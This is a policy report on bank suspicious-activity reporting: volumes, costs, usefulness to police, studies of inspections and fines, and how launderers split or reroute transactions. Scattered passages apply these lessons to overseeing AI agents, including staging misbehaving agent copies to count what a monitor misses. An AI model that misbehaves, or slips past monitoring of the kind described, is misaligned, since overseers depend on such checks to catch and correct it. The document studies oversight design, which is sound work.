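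Some of the waste comes from neglect. One software specialist told Redhead about regularly visiting medium-sized firms that had never changed the default settings. But Redhead thinks most of the waste comes from the task itself, because a bank has to look for criminal patterns without knowing for certain what they look like, and can search only its own data. Broad rules flag many innocent customers, but narrowing them makes the bank miss too much criminal activity.

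Alerts from employees seem to lead to reports much more often. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50% to 60% of them did, because staff had already checked whether the activity made sense. This is a reason to give people who work alongside AI agents an easy way to report them, although employees will see only a small part of what a large fleet of agents does.

### Volume and cost

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that SAR filings nationwide rose from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 to 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in 2025, which is about 13,000 a day. Currency reports reached 21.5 million in 2025. Banks and other deposit-taking institutions filed 2.6 million of the SARs in 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). About 335,000 institutions and other filers send FinCEN reports of some kind,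 but ten of them filed about 45% of the SARs in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*.

Estimates of the time spent on each suspicious activity report (SAR) differ by a factor of more than ten. In 2024 FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours. A Bank Policy Institute survey put it at 21.41 hours, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. At 4.8 million SARs a year, the first estimate implies 9.5 million hours of work and the second 103 million.

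Most of the gap exists because the banks count much of the work that precedes the form, such as reviewing alerts and turning some of them into cases, and FinCEN's estimate leaves it out.

The institute's earlier survey provides a rough check on FinCEN's figure. The 19 banks surveyed employed more than 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering compliance. At 2,000 hours a year each, that is about 44 hours for every SAR, but those employees also check new customers' identities, file currency reports and do other work. At 11 banks that GAO examined, reporting suspicious and other activity took 28% of compliance costs on average. Applying that share to the 44 hours gives about 12 hours per SAR. The two groups of banks differ, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it suggests that FinCEN's figure is much too low as a measure of the whole process.

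The banks GAO studied each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018. Compliance took a larger share of operating expenses at small banks, about 2% at each of the three smallest compared with less than 1% at each of the three largest. A reporting duty for companies that deploy AI agents could easily have the same effect, since a small company needs much of the same software and expertise as a large one.

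### The police case

Investigators do search the reports. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN counted about 2.5 million searches through its own tool, which 464 agencies can use, and another 61.4 million by federal agencies that have built the data into their own systems. The IRS's criminal investigators searched the data in 94% of their cases. At the FBI, 47.6% of active investigations in the organised-crime drug programme were linked to SARs or currency reports, as were 38.8% in complex financial crime and 15.1% in international terrorism.

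GAO, which neither files the reports nor uses them to catch criminals, reached a broadly similar conclusion. It surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that more than 72% had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Most of those who did found them useful for identifying new subjects or expanding an open investigation. Agencies searched the database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, 31% more than in 2014.

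None of these figures measures how much difference a report made. A search may find nothing, and a report about a suspect may add nothing to the case. For example, the main subject had a currency report in about two-thirds of the investigations that the IRS opened in fiscal 2025, but a restaurant owner under investigation for tax fraud may have several such reports just because restaurants take cash.

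The share of investigations that begin with a report is a stricter test. Fewer than one in eight of the investigations opened in fiscal 2025 began with a filing, so the IRS's head of criminal investigation somewhat overstates the case in calling the data "often the first signal that something isn't right" (Accounting Today, *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*). Nine in ten of the investigations that began with a filing began with a SAR. These judgement-based reports therefore start far more cases than threshold reports do, even though banks and other firms file less than a quarter as many.

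### The critics' case

In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) criticizes FinCEN's claim that the reports are more than 90% effective. The claim relies on a survey of people who use the data. About 1,400 responded, and 91% of those who search the data found it valuable. Anthony points out that investigators will nearly always welcome more information, especially when someone else pays for it. FinCEN warns in a footnote that low response rates may make the survey less useful.

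Anthony also sees a conflict between two of FinCEN's numbers, but both can be true. In the survey, 86% of users said they had used the data to open an investigation or examination, while less than 12% of IRS investigations began that way. The first number is a share of people and the second a share of cases, so an investigator who has opened one case from a report and nine from other sources counts toward the 86%, even though only 10% of that investigator's cases began with a report.

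The 275 investigations in Anthony's title are an estimate, which assumes 2,631 IRS investigations in 2025 based on earlier years. Applying FinCEN's figure of 11.7% gives about 308 that began with a report of any kind. The 275 is roughly the number that began with a SAR, but Anthony compares it with all 28.7 million reports, most of which are currency reports. The estimate also covers only one agency, while hundreds of others use the same data.

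These corrections do not resolve a more serious objection. Anthony argues that if most reports help only after the police have a suspect, the police could get a warrant and ask for the records then. FinCEN already runs a system for targeted requests, although it does not require a warrant. In fiscal 2025, law enforcement agencies used it to ask financial institutions about 6,883 subjects suspected of terrorism or money laundering, and received 64,259 positive responses. Targeted requests could probably replace part of what the reports do, but not the reports that first bring a suspect to the police's attention.

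AI developers have the same choice. A developer could send an authority a stream of reports about its agents, or it could store the logs and hand them over when the authority has a reason to ask. Storing the logs exposes less customer information, but it helps only if somebody else notices that something has gone wrong.

In its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of 12 global banks, says it does not believe that the growing number of reports has brought a proportionate benefit. According to the group, banks keep adding rules for theoretical risks, even when their own data show that these rules find almost nothing. When they replace old software, they try to ensure that the new version would reproduce every past report. They also file a report whenever they cannot fully verify that a flagged transaction is legitimate, which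 has gradually lowered the standard for reporting. Takáts's model predicts such defensive reporting when the fine for failing to report is high and a needless report costs little.

The Wolfsberg Group's members would save money if the rules were looser, and the police benefit from data that banks pay to produce. Neither side has evidence that could settle the disagreement, because almost nobody tracks what happens to individual reports.

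### Reports that nobody follows up

A report that draws no inquiry may still be correct and useful. The 4% in the Bank Policy Institute's survey includes only inquiries that banks knew about. An investigator who learns enough from a SAR in FinCEN's database has no reason to contact the bank.

Reports can also become useful years later. In 2017 Europol, the EU's police agency, found that only 10% of the reports reaching financial intelligence units in the EU were likely to have immediate investigative value, according to Redhead. The authorities kept the vast majority for possible later use. Former senior police officials interviewed for a 2019 study put immediate use even lower, at 1% to 2%. Redhead describes such figures as largely guesswork, since agencies do not usually trace how they use reports. Some good reports go unused because they concern crimes that are not a current priority or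 the authorities lack the staff to pursue them.

One investigation can also draw on many reports. For its 2025 awards, FinCEN received nominations for 37 successful prosecutions in which investigators had reviewed 16,172 reports, an average of 437 per case. These cases are not typical, but they show why dividing the number of investigations by the number of reports does not give a success rate.

Treating every follow-up as a success is the opposite mistake, because the investigator may clear the customer or may already have been investigating them for another reason.

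### Firms that report nothing

In some sectors the problem is too few reports. AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency and anti-money-laundering regulator, found that 98% of the country's wealth management businesses submitted no suspicious matter reports, the Australian equivalent of SARs, in 2025. Three businesses submitted nearly two-thirds of the sector's reports. In 2024, 92% of the businesses claimed to have no high-risk customers.

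A firm that files no reports has not necessarily broken the law, since a financial planner with 80 long-standing clients may go years without seeing anything suspicious. But if all the firms were alike, a year in which only 2% of them report would mean that each files in about one year out of 50. AUSTRAC wrote to the firms that it finds this hard to believe of a sector that criminals use to launder money and hide assets from the tax authorities. Its supervisory work also suggests that many of the firms encounter higher-risk situations.

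AUSTRAC says reports rose after it took a similar approach with non-bank lenders. This shows that firms respond to pressure, but the extra reports could reflect real suspicions, defensive reporting or both.

Some firms in a country can over-report while others report nothing, because firms face different risks and get different amounts of attention from regulators. A national total doesn't show this. If a reporting duty covered every company that deploys AI agents, a few large companies might send the authority too many reports while thousands of small ones sent none. The authority would notice the missing reports only if it had a list of every company with the duty to report and a rough idea of how many incidents to expect from each.

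### Missed cases

Counts of alerts and reports include only what somebody noticed. Fraud victims often complain, so the bank learns what its software missed. Money laundering rarely produces a complaint, and as one investigator told Redhead, "launderers don't leave a calling card," so the bank has less chance of learning what it missed.

Banks can partly check what a rule misses by lowering its threshold slightly and reviewing the extra transactions. If a rule flags cash deposits of $7,000 or more, lowering the threshold by 10% would also flag those from $6,300. That might reveal a customer who deposits $6,500 at a time, but not one who deposits $3,000 or who launders money through false invoices. The Wolfsberg Group doubts that such small adjustments produce meaningful results.

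It suggests that banks should also look at SARs that the software did not prompt, such as those that began with a tip from front-line staff. Suppose employees find 200 suspicious cases in a year, and the software had independently flagged 120 of them. The software would be catching 60% of suspicious activity if those cases were typical, but they probably are not, because staff tend to notice customers who behave oddly in person. Both the staff and the software may miss an online account that moves money quietly, and the estimate would not reflect it.

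Some laundering looks suspicious only when records from several banks are combined. US financial institutions are allowed to share information with one another for this purpose, but only about 65,500 suspicious activity reports (1.4% of the total) mentioned such sharing in fiscal 2025.

An AI developer could measure missed cases more directly by making copies of its agents misbehave in a test and counting how many incidents its monitor misses. The result would apply to deployed agents only to the extent that their misconduct resembled the staged misconduct.

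### FinCEN's proposed overhaul

On April 7, 2026, FinCEN proposed to change how regulators judge banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) separates "establishing" a programme, which means designing it well and keeping it up to date, from "maintaining" it, which means carrying it out. If a bank has established its programme properly, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action only over a significant or systemic failure to maintain it. Under the proposal, auditors could no longer substitute their subjective judgement for the bank's.

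When deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank gives law enforcement or national security officials "highly useful information" on the government's priorities, and whether it uses innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrate its programme's effectiveness. The bank would get no credit under either factor for the number of reports it files.

FinCEN had already asked for comments on a similar standard of usefulness in 2020, shortly before Congress passed a law to modernise the system. In 2024 FinCEN proposed programme rules, which FinCEN (2026) replaces. The law firm Orrick thinks the new version would leave the essential structure of banks' programmes unchanged (*FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements*, 2026).

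The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026. Three other banking regulators had issued matching proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve followed on July 7 (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). FinCEN has suggested that the rule take effect 12 months after it becomes final (JD Supra, *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, 2026). People in the industry disagree about whether the rule would make supervision smarter or just weaker (Haque, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, 2026).

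Both outcomes are plausible. A bank that no longer fears a penalty for one missed report has less reason to file defensively, but it may also look less carefully for suspicious activity. Some firms may report very little when they feel no pressure, as Australia's wealth managers show.

To reward useful reports, somebody also has to know which ones were useful. The Wolfsberg Group says that direct feedback from the authorities is the best evidence, and that without it banks have to rely on substitutes, such as how complex an investigation was or whether it uncovered a network. A bank could score well on these without helping to solve any crimes. An authority that collects reports on AI agents could avoid much of this problem by recording, from the start, who opened each report, which investigation it contributed to and whether its account of events proved correct.

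## Studies of what inspections and penalties do to banks' reporting

Gara and colleagues, who work at the Bank of Italy and its financial intelligence unit, estimated that inspections increased banks' reporting of suspicious transactions by about 18%. The raw differences are much larger. In Italy in 2012 and 2013, inspected banks filed an average of 32 reports a quarter, and the others filed fewer than 10. Among the inspected banks, the average rose from 22 before the visit to 40 afterwards. But regulators may have chosen to visit large banks, which file more reports anyway, and reporting may have been rising for other reasons.

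### The Italian inspections

The data cover 736 banks over eight quarters, for a total of 5,603 quarterly observations. Inspectors visited 325 of the banks. Only 25 visits were mainly about suspicious transaction reporting, but 192 led to disciplinary action, 77 of them because of reporting failures.

Gara and colleagues use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in each inspected bank's reporting with the change at uninspected banks. Suppose a bank files 20 reports in the quarter before an inspection and 26 in the quarter after, while a similar uninspected bank goes from 20 to 22. Something other than the inspection, such as a wave of fraud, probably explains two of the first bank's six extra reports, so the estimated effect of the inspection is four reports. Gara and colleagues give more weight to uninspected banks that resemble the inspected ones in type,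 size, region, past reporting and an earlier compliance score.

| Reports per bank per quarter | Average | Extra after an inspection | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All reports | 20.0 | 3.6 | 18% |
| Authority rates the risk as low | 10.0 | 1.6 | 16% |
| Authority rates the risk as high | 10.0 | 1.7 | 17% |
| Bank rates the risk as low | 7.0 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Bank rates the risk as high | 12.9 | 2.2 | 17% |

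(The rows use slightly different samples, so the extra reports do not add up exactly.)

The authority's ratings matter most here because they help show whether nervous banks simply padded their reporting. If they had, low-rated reports would have risen much faster than high-rated ones, but both rose at about the same rate. The banks' own ratings were more flattering, with most of the new reports marked high-risk. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have looked harder and believed what they wrote, or may have wanted to give that impression.

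Nearly all of the increase came from inspections that led to disciplinary action. A visit alone added 1.2 reports a quarter, too few to distinguish from chance. Disciplinary action added another 4.1. It also raised the chance that a bank would file at least one report in a quarter by 20 percentage points, while a visit without action did not raise it. Disciplinary action ranged from a reprimand to a proposed fine, and there were too few data to separate the effects of each type, so the study cannot show how severe the action has to be.

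The main weakness is that regulators did not choose banks at random. Inspected and uninspected banks had followed similar trends over the previous year, which is reassuring, but inspectors may have known something that the data do not contain, such as a backlog of cases that a bank was about to report. Disciplinary action is even less random, because inspectors discipline banks where they find unreported transactions, and those banks have the most left to report. Disciplining a bank that already reports well might achieve nothing, or just make it nervous.

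The average increase of 3.6 reports is also not typical of the banks studied, since the median bank filed only two reports a quarter. In a version of the analysis without matching, banks of above-median size added about eight reports a quarter and smaller banks about two.

### Heavy fines and light ones

The American record looks much worse. Takáts noted that fines and reports both rose in the years around 2000 while money laundering prosecutions fell. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compares this record with that of the Netherlands. Both countries had moved from fixed reporting rules towards banks' own judgement, the United States in 1996 and the Netherlands in 2005, hoping to get fewer and better reports.

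In the United States, reports from banks and other deposit-taking institutions roughly quadrupled between 2000 and 2007. Regulators fined AmSouth Bank $50 million and ABN AMRO $80 million for failing to file. In the Netherlands, the maximum fine for failing to report was €150,000, and prosecutors settled most cases for €175 to €11,250. Dutch reports from everyone except money transfer firms halved, from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. Dutch convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007, and the country's intelligence unit judged 48% of banks' reports in 2007 to be suspicious.

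Unger and van Waarden think this supports Takáts's advice to lower fines, but they doubt that the United States could follow it. They trace the difference to legal culture. Dutch regulators advise and negotiate, while American firms expect lawsuits and severe punishment and protect themselves with paperwork.

The comparison is suggestive, but several other things changed at the same time. The Netherlands raised its automatic reporting threshold for banks from €10,000 to €15,000 in 2005, which would have reduced reports regardless of the fines. It had made money laundering a separate offence only in 2001, so convictions were likely to rise as prosecutors got used to the law. Its intelligence unit could also learn more from each report by checking it against police, tax and bank records. If money transfer firms are included, Dutch reports rose in 2007, to 214,040, largely because Western Union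 and MoneyGram had become subject to the reporting duty.

The Dutch pattern did not last either. DNB, the Dutch central bank, later described a sharp rise in banks' reports as the banks worked harder to comply with the law. DNB's enforcement powers had grown by then.

### Did Italian banks cry wolf?

Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues conclude that Italian banks probably did cry wolf, although the inspection study seems to suggest otherwise. They studied 2009 to 2012, after Italy gave banks more discretion over what to report. Nobody can observe how much evidence a bank requires before it files a report, so the researchers infer it from the number of reports relative to recorded crime in each province. On this measure, banks required less evidence every year.

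The authority dismissed 7.5% of the reports it analysed in 2008, 20.7% in 2009 and 13.1% in 2010. These dismissals are the paper's best evidence of over-reporting. The rate fell to 4.0% in 2011, which dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute to a new computer system at the authority rather than to better reports. The authority was also falling behind by then. It analysed 37% fewer reports in 2011 than financial firms sent it, and the dismissal rate excludes reports it had not analysed.

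The rest of the test is weaker. The measure of required evidence is calculated from the number of reports, so it will almost automatically fall when reports rise. The claim that banks missed fewer cases comes entirely from the theoretical model, because the paper had no data on missed cases. The paper also concludes that reporting was close to the level that deters the most laundering. That conclusion depends on laundering falling when banks require more evidence. The paper's text reports such a fall, but its table shows coefficients with the opposite sign. The paper acknowledges that its regressions do not establish cause and effect.

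Differences in the level of punishment might explain these mixed findings. In Takáts's model, moderate fines produce useful reports and very large ones produce too many. Italian penalties, which included reprimands, might have been in the useful range, and American penalties above it. This is plausible, but none of these studies varies the penalty while holding everything else constant. The Netherlands also fits poorly, because the model predicts that banks facing trivial fines will not monitor at all.

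A better explanation is that the two Italian studies measure different things. Gara and colleagues compare banks with one another, which removes any effect common to all of them. If a new law leads inspected and uninspected banks alike to file more defensive reports, the increase cancels out. Italian banks could therefore have all lowered their standards for filing reports after 2009, while inspections in 2012 and 2013 still improved reporting at the banks that had neglected it.

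### From reports to convictions

Additional reports rated high-risk are useful only if they lead to results, such as convictions. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) compared reports in EU countries between 2006 and 2014 with convictions up to five years later. The two appear related at first, since a country with twice as many reports per person had about 39% more convictions the following year.

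That could happen even if the police never opened a report, because when laundering increases, both banks and detectives notice more of it. Jensen and colleagues therefore compared each country with its own past and adjusted for the trend that all the countries shared. The link between reports and convictions was then no longer statistically detectable. The data have large gaps, with no conviction figures for France and four other countries, so the study could have missed a modest effect. But reports per person more than tripled in the average country over the period, so if extra reports did much to help convict launderers, the analysis should still have shown some sign of it.

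### Effects on crime

*No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025), the best-designed study of final outcomes, looks at inspections of whole countries. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, reviews each country about once a decade. The study compares countries under review with similar countries that were not. Each round of reviews mostly follows the order of the last, so a country's turn depends little on how much crime it has at the time. This makes the reviews closer to random than the Italian inspections were.

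Detected cases of money laundering rose by 31%, but corruption, fraud, human trafficking, drug prices and overdoses did not measurably change in the four years after the review. Cross-border trade fell by 3.7%, while foreign direct investment rose by 8.1%.

Fracassi and colleagues warn against concluding that the rules do nothing about crime. Crime data are noisy, four years may be too short, and criminals may move their money to a country with weaker controls. Better detection also raises recorded crime while deterrence lowers it, so the two effects could cancel out. This last argument applies to fraud but not to drug prices or overdose deaths, which better bank reports would not raise. But so many other things affect drug prices and overdose deaths that a small effect of bank monitoring would be hard to see.

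Another approach is to look at what criminals pay to launder money, because effective controls should make it expensive. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) reviews the research and finds no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive, although it does find that the system helps investigators. The blog Moneyness (2023) defends the controls, pointing out that drug traffickers who smuggle cash from the Netherlands to Colombia pay about 15% of its value, while a bank transfer would cost them around 0.5%. They would be unlikely to pay that much if they could simply use a bank.

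These positions are compatible. Laundering can cost far more than it would without any rules and still be no more expensive than it was 20 years ago, despite the rules added since. Prices also vary widely. *Name Your Price* (Nazzari and Favarin, 2026) found that in large US cases, the median fee was 7% for the proceeds of drug trafficking and fraud and 26% for cybercrime. Enforcement doesn't account for all of these fees. Ferwerda argues that launderers can charge high prices partly because they have local monopolies and because criminals eventually need them to spend their money. If so, the rules may work mostly like a tax on crime, making it less profitable without preventing much of it.

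### Inspecting an AI company or fining it

This evidence modestly favours having an authority that oversees AI companies inspect their monitoring rather than rely on large fines for missed incidents. The Italian study is the only one here that links a regulator's action to better information from particular firms. The record of fines is discouraging. Virtually every large American and western European bank has paid them, often in the billions of dollars and in many cases for violations that involved the board, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), which summarises Nazzari and Reuter's review. Banks' share prices barely react to the fines, and if anything they rise. Banks might have behaved even worse without the fines, but nobody has a comparison group to test this.

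The authority would have to inspect companies even if it preferred to fine them, because it can't punish a missed incident until it finds it. Italian inspectors looked for transactions that a bank should have reported, asked the bank to explain, and proposed a penalty if the explanation was inadequate. An AI authority could do the same with a company's logs. It would need the power to demand changes, since Italian visits that ended without action had little effect. Many of those banks may have had nothing to correct, but a company with poor monitoring has little reason to improve it if the inspector can't require it to.

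More than 85% of the improvement in countries' compliance with FATF standards came during the three-year review periods, although the gaps between reviews lasted about seven years. An AI company that knew its inspection date would probably concentrate its efforts around that date too.

The authority could also avoid the Italian study's main weakness by choosing some of the companies it inspects at random. If 2,000 companies deploy agents, it could inspect a random 300 and compare their later reports with those of the other companies. Too few companies develop the most advanced models for this to work with them. The authority could instead pick among their products at random, but a developer that learned from an inspection of one product would probably fix the others too, which would make the inspection's effect harder to measure.

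The regulator's own staff should rate the reports, ideally without knowing which companies had been inspected, because Italian banks' ratings of their own reports rose while the authority's ratings did not. Comparing how many staged incidents a company catches before and after an inspection would be even better, as long as the people who do the monitoring aren't warned about the staged incidents. None of the bank studies measured missed cases directly.

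## Evidence on splitting and rerouting transactions to avoid detection

When regulators push a bank to watch its customers more closely, customers with money to hide can adapt. They can split the money into payments that stay below a threshold, move it through a channel that nobody is watching, or spread it among identities that seem unconnected. Banks respond mainly by adding up related transactions, which works well against simple splitting but much less well once the money is spread across channels or identities.

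### Turning $48,000 into five deposits

In 1970, Congress required US banks to report large cash transactions. By the mid-1980s, criminals were splitting their deposits to avoid the reports, and Congress outlawed the practice in 1986 (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, *Searching for Smurfs*, 2023). The offence, called structuring, depends on the intent to evade a report, so it applies even when the money comes from a legal source, according to *What is Structuring?* by the fraud-prevention company Sardine. In 2015, prosecutors charged Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, with structuring withdrawals of more than $950,000, according to the Lincoln Daily News. In a 2012 complaint that became public in 2015, prosecutors accused a group of depositing more than $600,000 in small amounts at branches in New York, Miami and Las Vegas.

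Suppose somebody splits $48,000 in cash into five deposits of $9,600 to avoid triggering a report. Three kinds of rule might catch this. A transaction rule flags single deposits above $10,000. A customer rule flags anyone whose cash deposits reach $30,000 within 15 days, at any branch. A network rule applies the same limit to groups of accounts that share an address, a phone number or a recipient.

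| Who makes the five deposits | Transaction rule | Customer rule | Network rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer, at five branches over two weeks | No alert | Alert for $48,000 | Alert for $48,000 |
| Five couriers with accounts at one bank, who all pay the same company | No alert | No alert | Alert for $48,000 |
| Five couriers with accounts at five banks | No alert | No alert | No alert |

If one customer made all five deposits on the same day, the bank would also have to file a currency report. The couriers are often called smurfs or money mules, and some do not know they are laundering money.

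The common rule that flags deposits between $7,000 and $10,000 might flag all five $9,600 deposits, even if they were made at five different banks. But each bank's analyst would see only a single deposit by one customer, which is easy to dismiss.

Adding up deposits also flags honest people. A shop that takes $3,200 a day in cash and banks it every third day makes five deposits of $9,600 in 15 days, which matches the first row of the table. Five market traders who bank their takings and pay the same wholesaler look like the second row. An analyst can usually clear these customers by checking what their businesses do, but the bank has to pay for that work, and a hurried analyst may file a report instead. If the shopkeeper knows about the $10,000 rule and keeps her deposits small to avoid the paperwork, she is committing a crime.

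### Public thresholds and secret ones

If people are splitting transactions to stay under a threshold, unusually many transactions should fall just below it. Economists call this bunching. They measure it by fitting a smooth curve to the transactions farther from the threshold, then comparing the number just below the threshold with the number the curve predicts.

Some of the best evidence comes from cryptocurrency exchanges. In 2019, the Financial Action Task Force recommended that exchanges verify the identity of customers who trade at least 1,000 dollars or euros. Some countries adopted this threshold, some required exchanges to check everyone, and others had no rules yet. *How strong are international standards in practice?* (Nershi, 2025) compares trades at 22 exchanges under these different rules in the summer of 2020. Where the threshold applied, trades bunched just below it in five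 of the six markets studied. They did not bunch there where exchanges checked everyone or had no duty to check anyone.

The effect is smaller than the paper's text suggests. Nershi describes two to three times as many trades as expected below the threshold, and eight times as many for trades between Bitcoin and yen. But the paper's formula compares the excess with the number of trades expected in one $10 band, and the range below the threshold contains ten such bands. Across the whole range, the estimates therefore mean roughly 20% to 30% more trades than expected, and about 80% more for Bitcoin and yen.

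The British Virgin Islands introduced the threshold while Nershi was collecting data. Afterward, the share of Bitcoin trades in the $10 band just below $1,000 rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to unregulated exchanges, and the share of Ethereum trades rose by 3.4 points. This supports the main result, although the comparison covers only two exchanges in the islands and has little more than a week of data from before the change. Nershi also cannot tell criminals from people who just dislike sending an exchange a copy of their passport.

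Banks' own alert thresholds, however, are secret, and the evidence suggests that customers do not adjust their transactions to avoid them. Jensen and colleagues looked for bunching just below the thresholds in about 300,000 transactions from 2019 at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with some 440,000 clients, and found none. When the bank later dropped one of its thresholds, the pattern of transactions did not detectably change.

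This suggests that knowledge of the thresholds had not spread widely, but it can't rule out a small leak. In simulations, the test reliably detected splitting when it affected 0.5% of transactions. At 0.1%, it failed on the smaller of the two datasets, where that is about 50 transactions. The test could therefore easily miss a few launderers with help from someone inside the bank. Brendan Thomas, AUSTRAC's chief executive, said in a 2026 speech that insiders have given criminals detailed knowledge of monitoring thresholds, which let them stay just below those thresholds.

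Danish bank customers differ from crypto traders in many ways, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of secrecy. Still, the results are what one would expect if people can avoid only the thresholds they know about.

Nershi suggests checking trades at random instead, with a probability that depends on their size. Suppose an exchange checks 5% of trades below $1,000. Someone who splits $48,000 into 50 trades of $960 has a 92% chance of being checked at least once, while an honest customer who trades once has a 5% chance. Splitting then makes detection more likely, and most customers who make small trades are never checked.

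### Property buyers who did not adapt

People do not always try to evade a threshold. In 2016, FinCEN began issuing geographic targeting orders. These required title insurers, which protect buyers against ownership disputes, to report the real owner of any company that bought a home without a loan for more than a set price. The threshold was initially $1 million in Miami and $3 million in Manhattan. FinCEN eventually extended the orders to 22 counties and lowered the threshold to $300,000.

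An early study by Hundtofte and Rantala found that these purchases fell by about 70%. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, used the same data source over a longer period and found no measurable effect. Their main estimate is a fall of about 4%, with a margin of error from an 18% fall to a 12% rise. They attribute Hundtofte and Rantala's result to a mistake in identifying which buyers were companies.

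They also looked for evasion and found very little. Prices did not bunch below the thresholds. Companies did not clearly switch to mortgages from foreign banks or banks with poor compliance records, and purchases through trusts, which the orders exempted, did not rise. In the six counties with usable data, buyers did not stop using title companies. The same data do show prices bunching just below $1 million in New York City, where a 1% tax on the buyer starts at that price, so the method can detect bunching.

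Collin and colleagues think the orders failed because FinCEN barely enforced them. Title companies filed at most 89% of the reports they should have. FinCEN had examined only one of the 29 companies that filed, and as of 2020 officials knew of no property that the government had seized because of a report. Another possibility is that few of the purchases were criminal. The researchers doubt this, partly because 37% of the reports named someone who had also appeared in a SAR, but banks file SARs so readily that this is weak evidence.

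Some buyers may have evaded the orders by having a company name a false owner. If nobody checked, the sale would look the same in property records as sales did before the orders.

A lack of evasion therefore doesn't show that monitoring works. New Yorkers adjusted their prices to avoid a tax of $10,000 or more that they would certainly have owed, but launderers had little reason to avoid a report that nobody acted on.

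FinCEN later replaced the orders with a nationwide rule that had no price threshold, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The rule would have removed any benefit from splitting a purchase or understating its price, but it would have imposed high costs on ordinary buyers and sellers. It would have covered at least 800,000 transactions a year and cost between $428 million and $690 million in its first year, according to the law firm Foley. That is roughly $500 to $860 per transaction. In March 2026, a federal court in Texas struck the rule down, partly because FinCEN had not justified treating all such purchases as suspicious, according to Orrick's *District court vacates FinCEN's residential real estate reporting rule* (2026). Another federal court reached the opposite conclusion, according to Katten's *How Courts Are Clashing Over FinCEN Real Estate Rule*.

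### Commonwealth Bank's deposit machines

Banks sometimes open an unmonitored channel by accident. In May 2012, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia installed five machines that accepted cash and credited it to an account immediately. People could use them anonymously, at any hour and with no limit, and then send the money abroad. The machines took in less than A$1 million in the first month. Five years later, there were 805 machines taking in about A$1.7 billion a month. The bank did not assess the laundering risk before it installed them, according to the facts it agreed with AUSTRAC and published with *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018).

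Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more. Commonwealth Bank's software found them by searching for two transaction codes. In November 2012, the bank introduced a third code to fix an error message on its website, but nobody added it to the search. As a result, the bank failed to file 53,506 reports on time over nearly three years. These reports covered A$624.7 million and about 95% of the reportable deposits made through the bank's deposit machines. The bank found the fault only after the regulator, AUSTRAC, asked about two missing reports.

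A separate error left the account type blank in the records of 778,370 accounts, so some monitoring rules did not work on them. The bank noticed this error itself in June 2014 but did not restore monitoring on every account until October 2015.

In June 2018, the bank agreed to pay A$700 million, which AUSTRAC said would be the largest civil penalty in Australian corporate history if the court approved it. The late reports accounted for A$125 million and the unmonitored accounts for A$100 million, according to Banking Day's *CBA pays $700m to shut down money laundering case*.

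Only about 3% of the late reports were connected with money laundering syndicates under police investigation. Other launderers split their deposits, apparently to avoid a report that the machines were mostly failing to trigger. The bank's analysts noticed obvious structuring but often failed to report it, partly because of a mistaken policy of not reporting a customer again within three months for the same behaviour.

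The bank responded by limiting daily cash deposits, but how well this prevented splitting depended on whether the limit applied to cards or accounts. In November 2017, it capped cash deposits to personal accounts at A$20,000 a day for anyone using one of its own cards. A depositor could avoid the cap by using several cards, another bank's card, or a business account. In April 2018, the bank introduced a daily limit of A$10,000 for each account, with higher limits for some businesses. Using more cards no longer helped, but depositors could still spread cash across several accounts. Two members of one syndicate had used false identification to open 29 accounts, which together could still have received A$290,000 a day.

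### Moving to another channel

When regulators watch one channel more closely, criminals can switch to another. Thomas says criminals look for institutions with lighter controls or faster sign-up. Gao et al. (2022) mention many anecdotes about criminals with "favorite banks", which may attract them by reporting little.

When the pandemic closed many restaurants and other cash businesses in spring 2020, financial firms reported a significant rise in structuring, according to *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024). The study suggests that criminals had been mixing illegal cash with these businesses' takings, and had to split their deposits when the businesses closed. This is plausible, but the pandemic also changed how honest people used cash, so a bank that compared customers with their own past behavior would have found many of them unusual.

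If the study is right, structuring is partly a fallback for launderers who have no business that could explain their cash. Adding up deposits does little to catch launderers who have one, because a restaurant that deposits $48,000 in two weeks may have earned it all from customers. To tell whether it had, the bank would have to know how many meals the restaurant serves.

The exchanges that monitor transactions can also relocate. Binance, one of the largest crypto exchanges, claimed to be registered in five different places within a few years, apparently in response to new rules. Nershi still expects most criminals to keep using regulated exchanges, because an exchange needs a banking relationship to turn large amounts of cryptocurrency into dollars, and unregulated exchanges struggle to get one. Regulators don't have to follow the money through every channel if they control something that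 all the channels need.

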